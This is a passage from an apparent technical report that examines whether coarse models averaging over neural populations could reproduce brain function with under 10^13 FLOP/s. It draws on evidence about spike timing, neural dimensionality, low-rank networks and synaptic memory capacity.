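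*Neural synchrony in cortical networks* objects that the model predicts small voltage fluctuations that follow a bell curve, whereas recordings from living animals show large, brief jumps separated by quiet periods. Such jumps would occur if many inputs arrived together. In that case, the timing of spikes matters and the neurons in a group aren't independent.

### What one extra spike does

London and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in a neuron in the rat barrel cortex leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to, and those spikes can cause more. The effect on each connected neuron is small, though, because if there are at least 1,000 of them, each has on average less than a 3% chance of firing an extra spike.

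London and colleagues took this result as evidence of high noise, because spikes also occur by accident. If cortex amplifies each accidental spike, two runs of the same circuit with the same input will soon produce different spikes. They calculated that this amplification would make a neuron's voltage vary by roughly 2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus, which is large compared with the gap of about 15 millivolts between the resting voltage and the firing threshold. They concluded that cortex must use either firing rates or very large, fast jumps in voltage. Since they rarely saw such jumps, they favoured rates.

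Carlsmith mentions a similar result from Izhikevich and Edelman, who added one spike to a simulated network that was producing millions. Within half a second, the whole pattern of firing was different. Real brains gain and lose spikes at random without breaking down, so he finds it plausible that they don't depend on the exact timing of each spike. He guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

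A rate code doesn't by itself justify merging neurons, however, because each neuron could have its own rate and every rate could matter. A model with a separate rate for each neuron would take more computation than one with spikes, because each of the 10^14 synapses would need about 200 FLOP/s instead of 0.1, for a total of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Marblestone, who thinks each synapse most likely needs 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike, also doubted that using rates would save much computation compared with his estimate.

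### Animals can detect a few active neurons

If the brain relied only on averages over thousands of neurons, changing one or a few of them shouldn't affect behaviour. Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond to a weak current in barrel cortex, then made single neurons fire short bursts of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials with no stimulation, but only about 5% of the bursts led to an extra response. The effect varied greatly from neuron to neuron and was stronger for neurons that were probably inhibitory.

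Single neurons can therefore influence behaviour, but this doesn't rule out averaging. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* suggests that rodents may detect the stimulation because it changes the firing rate of the local network. A model that tracked the local rate could respond to the same change.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues made the experiment more precise in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020). They gave neurons in the barrel cortex of mice a light-sensitive protein that let a laser activate chosen cells, and a second protein that glows when a cell is active. The mice earned sugar water by licking when they detected the stimulation. Training began with light that activated many neurons at once, and the researchers gradually reduced the number.

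In 11 sessions with six mice, the animals started detecting the stimulation once about 14 neurons were active, and their performance levelled off at about 37 active neurons. Each active neuron fired roughly ten spikes. By comparison, the upper layers of a single barrel, the patch of cortex that serves one whisker, contain about 2,000 neurons.

Whether stimulating 14 neurons would show up in a coarse model depends on how correlated the neurons in the population are. A population of 10,000 neurons, each firing 0.1 spikes per second, normally produces 500 spikes in half a second. If the neurons fire independently, that total typically varies by about 22, so the 140 extra spikes from stimulation stand out clearly. With a correlation of only 0.01 between neurons, the total varies by about 225, and the stimulation is hard to tell from an ordinary fluctuation. The mice's sensitivity is therefore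 a problem for averaging only if the neurons are correlated in this way.

Another of the study's results favours averaging. The mice got better at detecting small groups of neurons from one session to the next, whether the researchers stimulated the same neurons or different ones. The probability of a lick rose by 12 percentage points with the same neurons and 9 with different ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would expect this if the rest of the brain responded to how many neurons were active and not to which ones.

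On the other hand, the activity of the surrounding neurons fell as the researchers activated more targets. The ratio of neurons that became more active to neurons that became less active was 1.30 on trials with stimulation and 1.24 on trials without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The mice's responses followed the activity of the target neurons and had little to do with the activity around them. An average over the whole patch might therefore hide the signal the mice were using. It's hard to be sure, because the glow is a slow and indirect measure of spikes.

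The task was also easy to do using only the neurons' average activity, since the mice just had to notice that something had happened. You could test whether it matters which neurons are active by rewarding the mice for distinguishing activity in one set of 30 neurons from activity in another set of 30 in the same patch.

### Neurons that carry different information

An average loses information whenever neighbouring neurons represent different things. Suppose half the neurons in a patch fire more when an object moves left, and the other half fire more when it moves right. The average over the patch is the same in both cases. You need two averages, one for each half, and the difference between them gives the direction.

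Taking the difference also removes noise that the two halves share. If each half has n neurons and any two neurons have correlation ρ, whether or not they are in the same half, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. For ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, that is 0.018σ², well below the limit of 0.1σ² for a single average. A brain can therefore get more out of many neurons if they differ than if they are duplicates.

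Ohki and colleagues found in 2005 that the arrangement of neurons in the visual cortex depends on the species. In cats, neighbouring neurons respond best to edges at nearly the same angle. In rats, neurons with different preferred angles sit side by side, so a model that grouped neurons by location would average away the angle. Dalgleish and colleagues note that neurons with similar preferences tend to excite one another, and that in a study of visual cortex, learning appeared to carry over only to neurons with preferences like those of the trained ones. Where neurons with different preferences are mixed together, a modeller would have to group them by function, and each group might contain far fewer neurons than the whole patch.

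Averaging can give the wrong output as well as lose information. If two neurons follow the ReLU rule and their inputs are 1 and −1, their outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Applying the rule to their average input, 0, gives 0 instead. Wilson and Cowan's S-shaped curve can correct for this if the spread of inputs across the group is stable. But if the spread changes with what the animal is seeing or thinking about, the same average input can lead to different average outputs, and no single curve can give them all.

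Timing is another problem for coarse models. Carlsmith gives the example of owls, which locate prey partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear. Neurons in the owl's auditory system change their firing rates in response to differences of less than 10 microseconds, although a spike lasts about a millisecond. A model that updates its populations every 10 milliseconds would miss these differences, which are over 1,000 times shorter.

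Running a whole brain model at that resolution would take a lot of computing power, but it is probably unnecessary. A program could compare the sound at the two ears 100,000 times a second for each of 40 possible delays, at two operations per comparison, which takes 8 million FLOP/s. Repeating this for 100 bands of pitch takes 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^13. Carlsmith suggests that such precise timing may be rare, or may depend on combining many less precise inputs. It would raise the estimate a lot only if it were common throughout the brain.

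### Does one neuron need a deep network?

The most direct challenge to coarse models comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a seven-layer network to imitate one simulated cortical neuron. By Carlsmith's count, running that network takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough for 500 neurons.

The imitation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigns a higher chance of a spike to the first about 99% of the time. But predicting a cell exactly is different from doing what the cell does for the brain. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict even though it can't do everything a supercomputer can.

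Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would narrow this gap. Researchers would try to teach a real neuron something the team's network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task.

The amount of computation also depends on what the imitation has to predict. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues built a two-layer network to predict a detailed model neuron's firing rate rather than the timing of each spike. It explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. If the brain uses mainly firing rates, predicting them is closer to the accuracy its tasks require than predicting each spike.

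Even for exact prediction, seven layers were more than necessary. Marblestone wanted to know how thoroughly Beniaguev and colleagues had searched for smaller networks. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the earlier network had millions. Its model has slowly fading memory variables and combines its inputs in two stages, as dendritic branches might. At two operations per parameter per millisecond, it would take about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the earlier network. For 10^11 neurons, that is still 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so smaller imitations of single neurons don't lead to an estimate below 10^13 FLOP/s.

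A coarse model has to avoid simulating single neurons, so it matters whether the complexity inside a neuron affects the group's average. Some of it may not, because the details of one cell's spike times disappear when you average over hundreds of cells. But some dendrites respond strongly only when several inputs arrive close together on the same branch. If learning has arranged the inputs this way, a group's average output depends on which inputs are active together, and averaging the inputs discards that information.

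### Replace a group by its average

You can test averaging directly by replacing the neurons in a group with their average and checking what gets worse. The easiest way is to record many neurons while an animal performs a task, then train a program, called a decoder, to infer from their activity what the animal saw or is about to do. You can then train a second decoder on the group averages and compare the two on trials that weren't used to train either one.

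The test should vary group size. With the middle budget's inputs, an estimate below 10^13 FLOP/s requires averages that work at 250 or more neurons per variable. If averaging worked only for groups of ten, that would show that neurons are somewhat redundant, but the estimate would still be too high. It would also help to compare groups of neighbouring neurons with groups of neurons that respond alike, because averaging may work only for the latter.

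A decoder may use information that the brain doesn't use, so a drop in its accuracy doesn't prove that behaviour would suffer. A small drop in average accuracy can also mean a serious loss. Stephen Baccus, another neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that standard accuracy scores don't measure how much a signal matters, and gave the example of a model that misses a tiger in the bushes. The test also needs more than one task, because averages that preserve the direction of a moving object may lose its colour.

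Changing the activity itself gives stronger evidence. Using the method of Dalgleish and colleagues, an experimenter could hold a group's total activity constant while changing which neurons produce it. If behaviour stays the same across many patterns and several demanding tasks, the group's average is probably enough for those tasks. If mice can learn to tell the patterns apart, the average leaves out information the brain can use, though its ordinary tasks may not need it.

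Replacing one group is still much easier than replacing all of them. The rest of the brain may compensate for one poor signal, but small errors may add up when every average is computed from other averages. The decisive test would be whether a complete model of a circuit, built only from averages, can take the circuit's normal inputs and do its job as well as the neurons did.

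## Measure how many variables describe neural activity

Recordings of many neurons at once can help check the middle budget's placeholder of ten variables for each population of 10,000 neurons. If neurons vary together, their joint activity can be described with fewer independent variables than there are neurons. The number needed is the dimensionality of the activity. Published values range from about five to many hundreds, and much of the difference comes from what the animal was doing, how long the recording lasted and how the researchers counted dimensions.

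### From a recording to a number of dimensions

A recording of N neurons can be divided into short time steps. The N firing rates in one step are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the whole recording is a cloud of these points. If two neurons always fire at the same rate, their points fall on a diagonal line, and one number is enough to locate each point. If a third neuron always fires at the average rate of two others, the points for all three lie on a flat sheet, and two numbers are enough. Neuroscientists use the term "neural manifold" for the line, sheet or curved surface that the activity stays close to.

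Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions of the cloud. It subtracts each neuron's average rate and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. It then repeatedly finds the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all earlier ones, until there are N directions. Each direction, or principal component, is a weighted mix of neurons. In practice, a computer calculates them all from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the variance along each one, written λ, is its eigenvalue.

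You can then count how many components it takes to reach some share of the total variance, such as 80%. Another common measure is the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four components have variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 10² / (25 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 100/36, or about 2.8. Four equal variances would give 4, and a single component with all the variance would give 1. The 80% rule gives two dimensions for the same example, and a 90% rule gives three.

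### Recordings with few dimensions

Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, who describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons with about ten variables. This is close to what the middle budget assumes. Ten variables for 10,000 neurons is one for every 1,000, and staying below 10^13 FLOP/s requires no more than one for every 250.

Much of the other evidence for low numbers comes from studies of movement, which Humphries (2020) reviews in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*. He and his colleagues recorded motor neurons during the escape gallop of the sea slug *Aplysia* and found that five to eight components account for 80% of the variance. Gallego and colleagues found that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys occupies a similar low-dimensional space in different tasks, and that the signals for reaching in different directions can stay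 stable for weeks to years.

Sadtler and colleagues tested whether a monkey can produce neural activity outside its usual low-dimensional space. The monkey moved a cursor using only the activity of about 90 recorded units in its motor cortex, which normally varied in about ten dimensions. The researchers then changed the rule that turned activity into cursor movement. The monkey relearned faster and controlled the cursor more accurately when the new rule used patterns inside the ten-dimensional space than when it required patterns outside it. So the circuit probably limits which patterns the monkey can readily produce, at least over the short time it had to learn.

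But these recordings cover a tiny part of the circuit. Humphries puts the number of neurons in a macaque's primary motor cortex at about 50 million, and finding ten dimensions in the activity of 90 units is weak evidence of how many dimensions describe the activity of all 50 million.

### What a short, simple task can reveal

Gao and Ganguli argued that many experiments couldn't have found more dimensions than they did. Neural activity changes smoothly, so its pattern is almost the same at two nearby moments or during two nearly identical movements. Suppose the pattern changes substantially only every 100 milliseconds and every 90 degrees of reaching direction. One-second reaches in all directions then produce about 10 × 4 = 40 distinct patterns, so the activity has about 40 dimensions at most, even if the brain could produce thousands. When the measured number of dimensions is close to this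 limit, recording more neurons won't raise it, but giving the animal a more varied task might.

Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, consider how many dimensions neural activity can show during a single reach. Activity in the cortex often stays correlated for about 100 milliseconds and a reach lasts about a second, so even independent neurons would show only about ten dimensions. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the dimensionality of 800 model neurons with random connections. Beyond the first 100 milliseconds or so, it can be as low as in recordings from monkey motor cortex. They advise caution because the theory is least reliable when the network receives strong input. But for a recording of about a second, the values their theory allows span only about three dimensions, so it is hard to tell a highly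 organised circuit from a random one.

A small number of samples also lowers the count. Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, derives the participation ratio to expect from n random samples of bell-curve data whose true participation ratio is d:

expected participation ratio ≈ d(n − 1) / (d + n)

With a true value of 100 and only 50 samples, you would measure about 33.

Amin's analysis of eight recordings from mouse visual cortex also shows how much the choice of stimuli matters. The mice watched stripes moving in different directions, which he sorted into eight groups. The average responses to the eight groups span four to six dimensions, out of a maximum of seven for eight averages. The fluctuations around those averages span 73 to 173 dimensions. Some of this is presumably noise, but the fluctuations also differ systematically between directions.

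### Recordings with many dimensions

In 2019, Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. According to Humphries, the responses didn't fit into any clearly defined subset of the 2,800 possible dimensions. The variance of successive components fell as a power law, so each component explained less of the variance than the one before, but there was no obvious cutoff.

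With a long tail like this, the dimensionality depends heavily on how you measure it. If the variance of the nth component is proportional to 1/n, the participation ratio of 2,800 components is about 44. But the first 44 components contain only about half of the variance, so a modeller who used the participation ratio to choose the number of variables would leave out the other half. Reaching 80% of the variance takes about 510 components.

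Object recognition may need fewer dimensions than this. Lehky and colleagues measured the average responses of 674 neurons to 806 stimuli in monkey inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They estimated that the responses of an unlimited number of neurons would have about 100 dimensions.

In a separate experiment, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex for an hour or more while the animals moved spontaneously. They found that 128 components accounted for about 86% of the population's variance, which they considered high-dimensional. Humphries points out that 128 is about 1% of the number of neurons, so you could equally call the activity low-dimensional. A FLOP/s estimate depends on the ratio of variables to neurons, which is one for every 78 here. At the middle budget's 25,000 FLOP/s per variable, the whole brain would need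 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

### Whether the count levels off

A whole brain area might have far fewer dimensions per neuron than a sample of it. Humphries suggests recording more and more neurons from the same population and checking whether the number of dimensions stops rising. If the number stops rising, most of the neurons in a large area add no new dimensions.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, expect the participation ratio to level off. They write it in terms of the covariances between neurons:

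participation ratio = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here, m is the average covariance between two neurons, s is how much the covariance differs from pair to pair, and v is how much the variance differs from neuron to neuron, all relative to the average variance. The participation ratio grows almost in proportion to N when N is small and approaches 1/(m² + s²) when N is large.

Very weak correlations are enough to produce this limit. With m = 0, s = 0.05 and v = 1, the participation ratio is about 44 for 100 neurons, 222 for 1,000 and 370 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 400. The limit comes from the combined effect of millions of small positive and negative correlations, so no two neurons need to be near-duplicates.

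Dahmen and colleagues applied the formula to 26 recordings from mouse visual cortex, with an average of 319 neurons each. In the example they plot, the predicted participation ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons. To check this kind of extrapolation, they imaged up to 10,000 neurons in frontal cortex and predicted the participation ratio of the larger groups from random samples of 275. The predictions agreed well with the measurements. They attribute the limit to strong feedback among neurons. In their theory, dimensionality as a share of the number of neurons is (1 − R²)², where R measures feedback strength and activity becomes unstable at R = 1. They estimate that R is above 0.8 in 93% of the activity states they identified, so in those states a network of 10,000 neurons would have fewer than about 1,300 dimensions.

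That share is low, but Dahmen and colleagues stress that the absolute number is at least in the hundreds. The mice were also only looking at a blank grey screen, a very undemanding visual task.

Manley and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2024, when they recorded up to a million neurons across mouse cortex. The number of reliable dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Both results can be correct. As Dahmen and colleagues point out, Manley and colleagues count significant components without weighting them by variance, while the participation ratio gives small components very little weight. A million neurons could therefore have a few hundred large components and many thousands of small but real ones. How many of the small ones a machine would need depends on whether the brain uses them in its tasks.

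Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (*Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, 2016) found that dimensionality in the taste cortex of alert rats grew linearly with the number of neurons recorded. It grew more slowly while the rats were responding to a stimulus than between trials. Linear growth in a small sample doesn't rule out a plateau with more neurons, because Dahmen and colleagues' formula also starts out almost linear.

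Growth rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on what is added to the sample. If dimensionality grows as N raised to some power, a smaller power means more redundancy. Amin gets a power of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35 from one recording of 11,311 neurons, depending on whether he adds random stimuli, stimulus directions in order, or neighbouring neurons. Random subsets of the same sizes would give almost the same value as neighbouring neurons, so that value is weak evidence of how the brain arranges its information.

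The table shows how much computing power the whole brain would need at different variable counts if each variable takes 25,000 FLOP/s. The 400 is an illustrative value in the range that Dahmen and colleagues describe, and 500,000 is Humphries's figure for the number of neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex.

| | Neurons | Variables | Neurons per variable | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
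| Middle budget (assumed) | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| Monkey motor cortex (Sadtler and colleagues) | 90 | 10 | 9 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Mouse visual cortex (Stringer and colleagues) | 10,000 | 128 | 78 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 400 variables per 10,000 neurons | 10,000 | 400 | 25 | 10^14 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 400 variables for the whole area | 500,000 | 400 | 1,250 | 2 × 10^12 |

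Although the monkey recording is a classic example of low dimensionality, it gives the highest total because it includes so few neurons. The last two rows differ only in whether the same 400 variables would describe the whole area, which changes the total by a factor of 50. The total could be low even if dimensionality kept rising with the number of neurons (N). If dimensionality rose as N^0.35, an area with 50 times as many neurons would have only about four times as many dimensions. But nobody has measured how many variables describe an entire area's activity while an animal does the full range of tasks that area supports.

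### Curved manifolds

PCA describes activity with flat spaces, so it can overcount the variables when the manifold is curved. For example, each neuron that tracks which way an animal's head is pointing fires most at its own preferred heading. As the animal turns through a full circle, the activity passes from one set of neurons to the next and back to the first, so the points form a closed loop. One variable, the heading, is enough to locate the activity on the loop. But the loop bends through many directions, because each heading involves different neurons, and PCA needs a component for each direction.

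*Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how large the error can be. It considers neurons that each respond most to one preferred combination of features, with responses falling off around it in a bell curve. For a single feature, the number of components PCA needs is inversely proportional to the width of the curve. For several features, it grows at least exponentially with the number of features. Very roughly, if one feature needs ten components, two need 100 and three need 1,000. The number can reach many thousands with only a few features, and more data or less noise would not fix this.

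The many dimensions that Stringer and colleagues found might therefore come from fewer variables on a strongly curved surface. Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry* that PCA finds only the larger space around such a surface, while nonlinear methods can find the surface itself but can fail when its shape is complicated.

Longer time steps can instead reduce the number of dimensions, because two neurons that fire a few milliseconds apart look correlated if you count spikes over half a second but uncorrelated if you count them over one millisecond. Humphries shows this with 95 *Aplysia* neurons. The 128 components in mouse visual cortex came from images taken twice a second, so he can argue both that 128 is too low because the steps are long and that it is too high because PCA ignores curvature.

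Even where a few variables are enough to describe the activity, the extra dimensions may be useful. Chung and Abbott explain that activity patterns are easier to sort into two categories if a flat boundary separates them than if the boundary has to curve. Spreading a signal over more dimensions can make a flat boundary possible, so the next neurons need only a weighted sum to sort the patterns. A machine that stored only the underlying variables would have to sort the patterns in some other way.

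### Does the brain use the few variables?

Humphries distinguishes two views of low dimensionality. Under the weak principle, reducing the activity of thousands of neurons to a few variables is a convenient way for scientists to make sense of their data. Under the strong principle, those variables are the signal the brain computes with, and the neurons produce that signal noisily. A neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left would, under the strong principle, be contributing to a shared pattern that means "left".

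A coarse model can safely drop all but the main variables only if something like the strong principle is true. Under the weak principle, the variance that PCA leaves out may include signals the brain needs. Humphries mentions "soloist" neurons, whose activity is mostly independent of nearby neurons. They contribute little to the main components, but modelling work suggests that in visual cortex they may be the neurons that respond most consistently to a stimulus.

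The best evidence for the strong principle comes from experiments that change neural activity. In the leech, Briggman and colleagues found neurons that behaved very differently depending on whether the nervous system was producing swimming or crawling. Changing the voltage of those neurons did not affect which behaviour occurred. However, changing the voltage of a different neuron, the one that contributed most to separating the two behaviours in the low-dimensional space, strongly biased the outcome. We would expect this if the shared pattern determines the behaviour, although manipulating a neuron can also have effects elsewhere in the circuit.

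Two other findings support this idea. Many circuits keep working after losing a few neurons. In *Aplysia*, a few components are enough to work out the motor commands going to the neck muscles, and adding more doesn't improve the result.

Humphries also lists facts that the strong principle doesn't explain. A survey of mouse cortex found 117 types of neuron, dendrites can carry out complex computations, and some neurons close to the senses fire with a precision of tens of microseconds. If a generic network can produce any low-dimensional signal, it is unclear why the brain would need these features. They don't disprove the principle, since the variety might help keep the circuit stable or have some other biological purpose.

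He concludes that the brain does both. The clearest low-dimensional systems control simple movements or track simple quantities such as heading, while vision has to represent a huge variety of things and probably needs many dimensions. A mixture like this does little to support a low estimate, because the high-dimensional parts account for most of the total. If 90% of neurons needed only one variable per 1,000 neurons and the other 10% needed one per 25, the 10% alone would take 10^13 FLOP/s.

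### Few variables can still be expensive to compute

Even if only ten variables describe a brain circuit's activity, computing their next values might still take a lot of computation. Similarly, a chess position takes only 64 numbers to write down, one for each square, but choosing a good move takes far more than 64 operations.

Networks with low-rank connections show where the cost comes from. Suppose 10,000 units all connect to one another, which makes 10^8 connections. At two operations per connection, each step takes 2 × 10^8 operations. The connections have rank 10 if the whole table of their strengths is a sum of ten simple tables, each made by multiplying one list of 10,000 numbers by another. A program can then take a shortcut:

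1. Use the first list of each pair to combine the 10,000 firing rates into ten totals. This takes 10 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 × 10^5 operations.
2. Use the second lists to calculate every unit's input from the ten totals, which takes another 2 × 10^5.

The total is 4 × 10^5 operations per step, a 500-fold reduction. In 2018, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic showed that low-rank connections produce low-dimensional activity in networks like this. According to Humphries, later work by Ostojic's group found that such networks can perform tasks used to test working memory and decision-making with only one or two dimensions of activity. The group also found that training a network on a task tends to create low-rank structure in its connections.

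A 500-fold reduction still leaves the estimate above 10^13 FLOP/s, because the computation grows with the number of units. The whole brain would need 10^7 of these networks, which would take 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 100 steps per second. Even with rank 1, each unit needs four operations per step, for a total of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The 500-fold reduction is relative to a network that updates every connection at every step, which takes far more computation than updating synapses only when spikes arrive.

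To save more, you have to avoid calculating the units altogether. In a rank-1 network, a single variable κ determines every unit's input, and it changes like this:

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ φ(mᵢκ)

The input to unit i is mᵢκ, φ is the S-shaped curve that turns this input into a firing rate, and nᵢ is how much the unit's rate contributes to κ. Although κ is the only variable, the sum has a term for each of the N units.

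Sometimes the sum has a simple formula. Suppose the network is very large, the pairs of numbers mᵢ and nᵢ are random draws from a bell-curve distribution with average zero, and φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), an S-shaped curve that Zhao and colleagues use because it has convenient averages. Then the equation becomes:

dκ/dt = −κ + cκ / √(1 + πs²κ²/2)

Here, c is the covariance between mᵢ and nᵢ, and s² is the variance of mᵢ. Updating κ now takes about ten operations, whether the network has 10,000 units or a billion. With c = 2 and s = 1, κ settles at about 1.38 or −1.38, depending on where it started. The network can therefore store the answer to one yes-or-no question, and this can be reproduced without simulating all its units.

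The formula is simple because it depends on only two facts about the connections, c and s. A model that mixes several groups of units, each with its own statistics, can behave in more complicated ways without a separate calculation for every unit. But if learning has given each unit its own role, a few statistics may not capture what the units do together, and the sum may have no short formula.

A modeller could still try to approximate the sum by training a smaller network to predict how the ten variables change. A hidden unit that takes in ten variables and contributes to ten outputs needs about 40 operations per step. The middle budget allows each population 500 local operations per step, enough for about 12 hidden units. Raising the total to 10^13 FLOP/s would allow about 200. If 200 units could replace 10,000 neurons in many different circuits, the case for a low estimate would be much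 stronger. Measuring dimensionality can't show whether they could, because it doesn't tell us how many operations are needed to update the variables.

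## Check that the coarse model can hold what a brain has learned

Even if 200 hidden units could update the variables of any population, the model would still need to store what a person has learned. If the brain stores this knowledge in its synaptic weights, as many researchers think, averaging could erase it, because a pattern of weights can change while every average stays the same. For example, a connection from neuron A to neuron C might link lightning to thunder, and one from B to D might link smoke to fire. If you rewire them so that A connects to D and B to C, the average connection from A and B to C and D stays the same, but the network now links lightning to fire. A model that recorded only the average would represent both networks identically.

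The middle budget has 10^8 variables with 100 inputs each, so learning could adjust 10^10 connection strengths. The brain has at least 10,000 synapses for each of these strengths. Whether 10^10 strengths are enough to hold what a brain has learned depends on how much of its synaptic capacity the brain uses.

### What synapses could store

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse, which is closely related to its strength. They reconstructed tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and compared pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had much the same history of activity, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. In 17 pairs, the standard deviation within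 a pair was typically only 8% of the pair's average size.

Synapses in the tissue varied in size by a factor of 60. If each size is about 17% larger than the one below it, an ideal observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, and 26 sizes cover the whole range (1.17^26 is about 60). Specifying one size out of 26 takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 60 to 600 terabytes.

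This estimate extrapolates from a few synapses in one region of the rat brain to the whole human brain. It could be too low, because more accurate measurements might reveal finer differences between synapses, and because the choice of which neurons to connect can also store information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* bounds how much that choice can store by the number of places where a new synapse could grow. For example, a choice among 1,000 possible targets can store up to about 10 bits.

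### What people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much people remember from their performance instead of from anatomy. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard music, then took memory tests minutes to days later. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the method compares the scores of people who saw the material with those of people who didn't, converts the difference into bits, and divides by the time spent memorising. The result was about two bits per second for every kind of material, or about 3 × 10^9 bits over 70 years of 16-hour days. Landauer's estimates by several different methods came out around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

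*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) makes a similar estimate for knowledge of a language. Nearly all of that information is word meanings, estimated from 40,000 words that each have a position in a 300-dimensional space of meanings, at one bit per dimension. The table uses 4.7 bits per connection for the coarse model too, to make the comparison fair.

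| | Bits |
|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 |
| Coarse model with 10^10 connection strengths | 4.7 × 10^10 |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | about 10^9 |
| Knowledge of a language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | about 1.25 × 10^7 |

The coarse model has a ten-thousandth of the brain's raw capacity but 47 times what Landauer thought people remember.

Some of the gap between synaptic capacity and memory arises because a brain can't measure its synapses directly, as a microscope can. A synapse releases its chemicals at random, so its response to one spike is a poor guide to its strength. By Bartol and colleagues' formula, a synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs about 1,300 spikes to average out the randomness to within 8%, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. New memories also automatically overwrite old ones when synapses have a limited number of strengths, as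 Barrett and van Rossum (2008) point out in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*. A brain that spread each memory over many synapses would lose less to noise and overwriting, but would store far less than 4.7 bits per synapse.

The rest of the gap may come from what Landauer left out. Merkle notes that the estimate doesn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle. It also measures what people retain from a picture or a text, but not what they need to be able to see or read. Landauer made a similar distinction in the title of his 1988 reply to a critique, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. So 10^9 bits could be much too low for a machine that has to do everything a brain does.

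Landauer also speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their "hardware" capacity is so much larger than what they store. If he was right, a model with a ten-thousandth of that capacity might store the facts but be worse at using them. Landauer's figure is therefore only weak evidence that the coarse model is big enough, though the model is not obviously too small.

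### Storing many numbers and using few

If 10^10 numbers are too few, a defender of the low estimate can add memory without adding much arithmetic. But Carlsmith's assumption of enough memory doesn't cover unrealistic amounts. Unlimited memory would allow a giant table listing the right output for every possible input, which would need almost no arithmetic.

A mixture-of-experts network is a realistic way to store many numbers and use few of them at a time. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. A small network, the router, scores the experts for each input and sends the input only to those with the highest scores, so the others do no computation. If a layer has 100 experts of equal size and uses two for each input, it stores 50 times as many numbers as it uses. Many large language models have this design.

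The same could work for the middle budget, in which each population has 1,000 connection strengths. If each population had 1,000 alternative sets of strengths and used one set at a time, the model would store 10^13 numbers, and updating the populations would still take 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Choosing a set also takes computation. If the score for each set is a weighted sum of the population's ten variables, scoring all 1,000 sets takes 20,000 operations, eight times as many as updating the population once. Choosing at every 10-millisecond step would raise the total to about 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, while choosing once a second would add only 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

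The synaptic estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s stays low in a similar way, because each synapse is rarely active. A coarse model with 10^14 stored numbers would have to use fewer than one in 2,000 of them at each step to stay below 10^13 FLOP/s.

Such a model would need 200 terabytes to store 10^14 numbers at two bytes each, and training would have to find useful values for all of them. It would also change the argument for the low figure. If a machine needs as many stored numbers as the brain has synapses, the detail that averaging removes is probably important, and the machine saves computation by using that detail selectively.

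Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic, even without the extra sets. The middle budget uses 10^10 connection strengths 100 times a second. At two bytes each, that requires reading 2 terabytes per second. A V100 can read only about 0.9 terabytes per second from its main memory, so it would be too slow, even though the arithmetic takes only 2.5% of its maximum FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report the same problem in detailed simulations of mammal brains, where the main hardware bottlenecks are memory capacity and the connections between processors.

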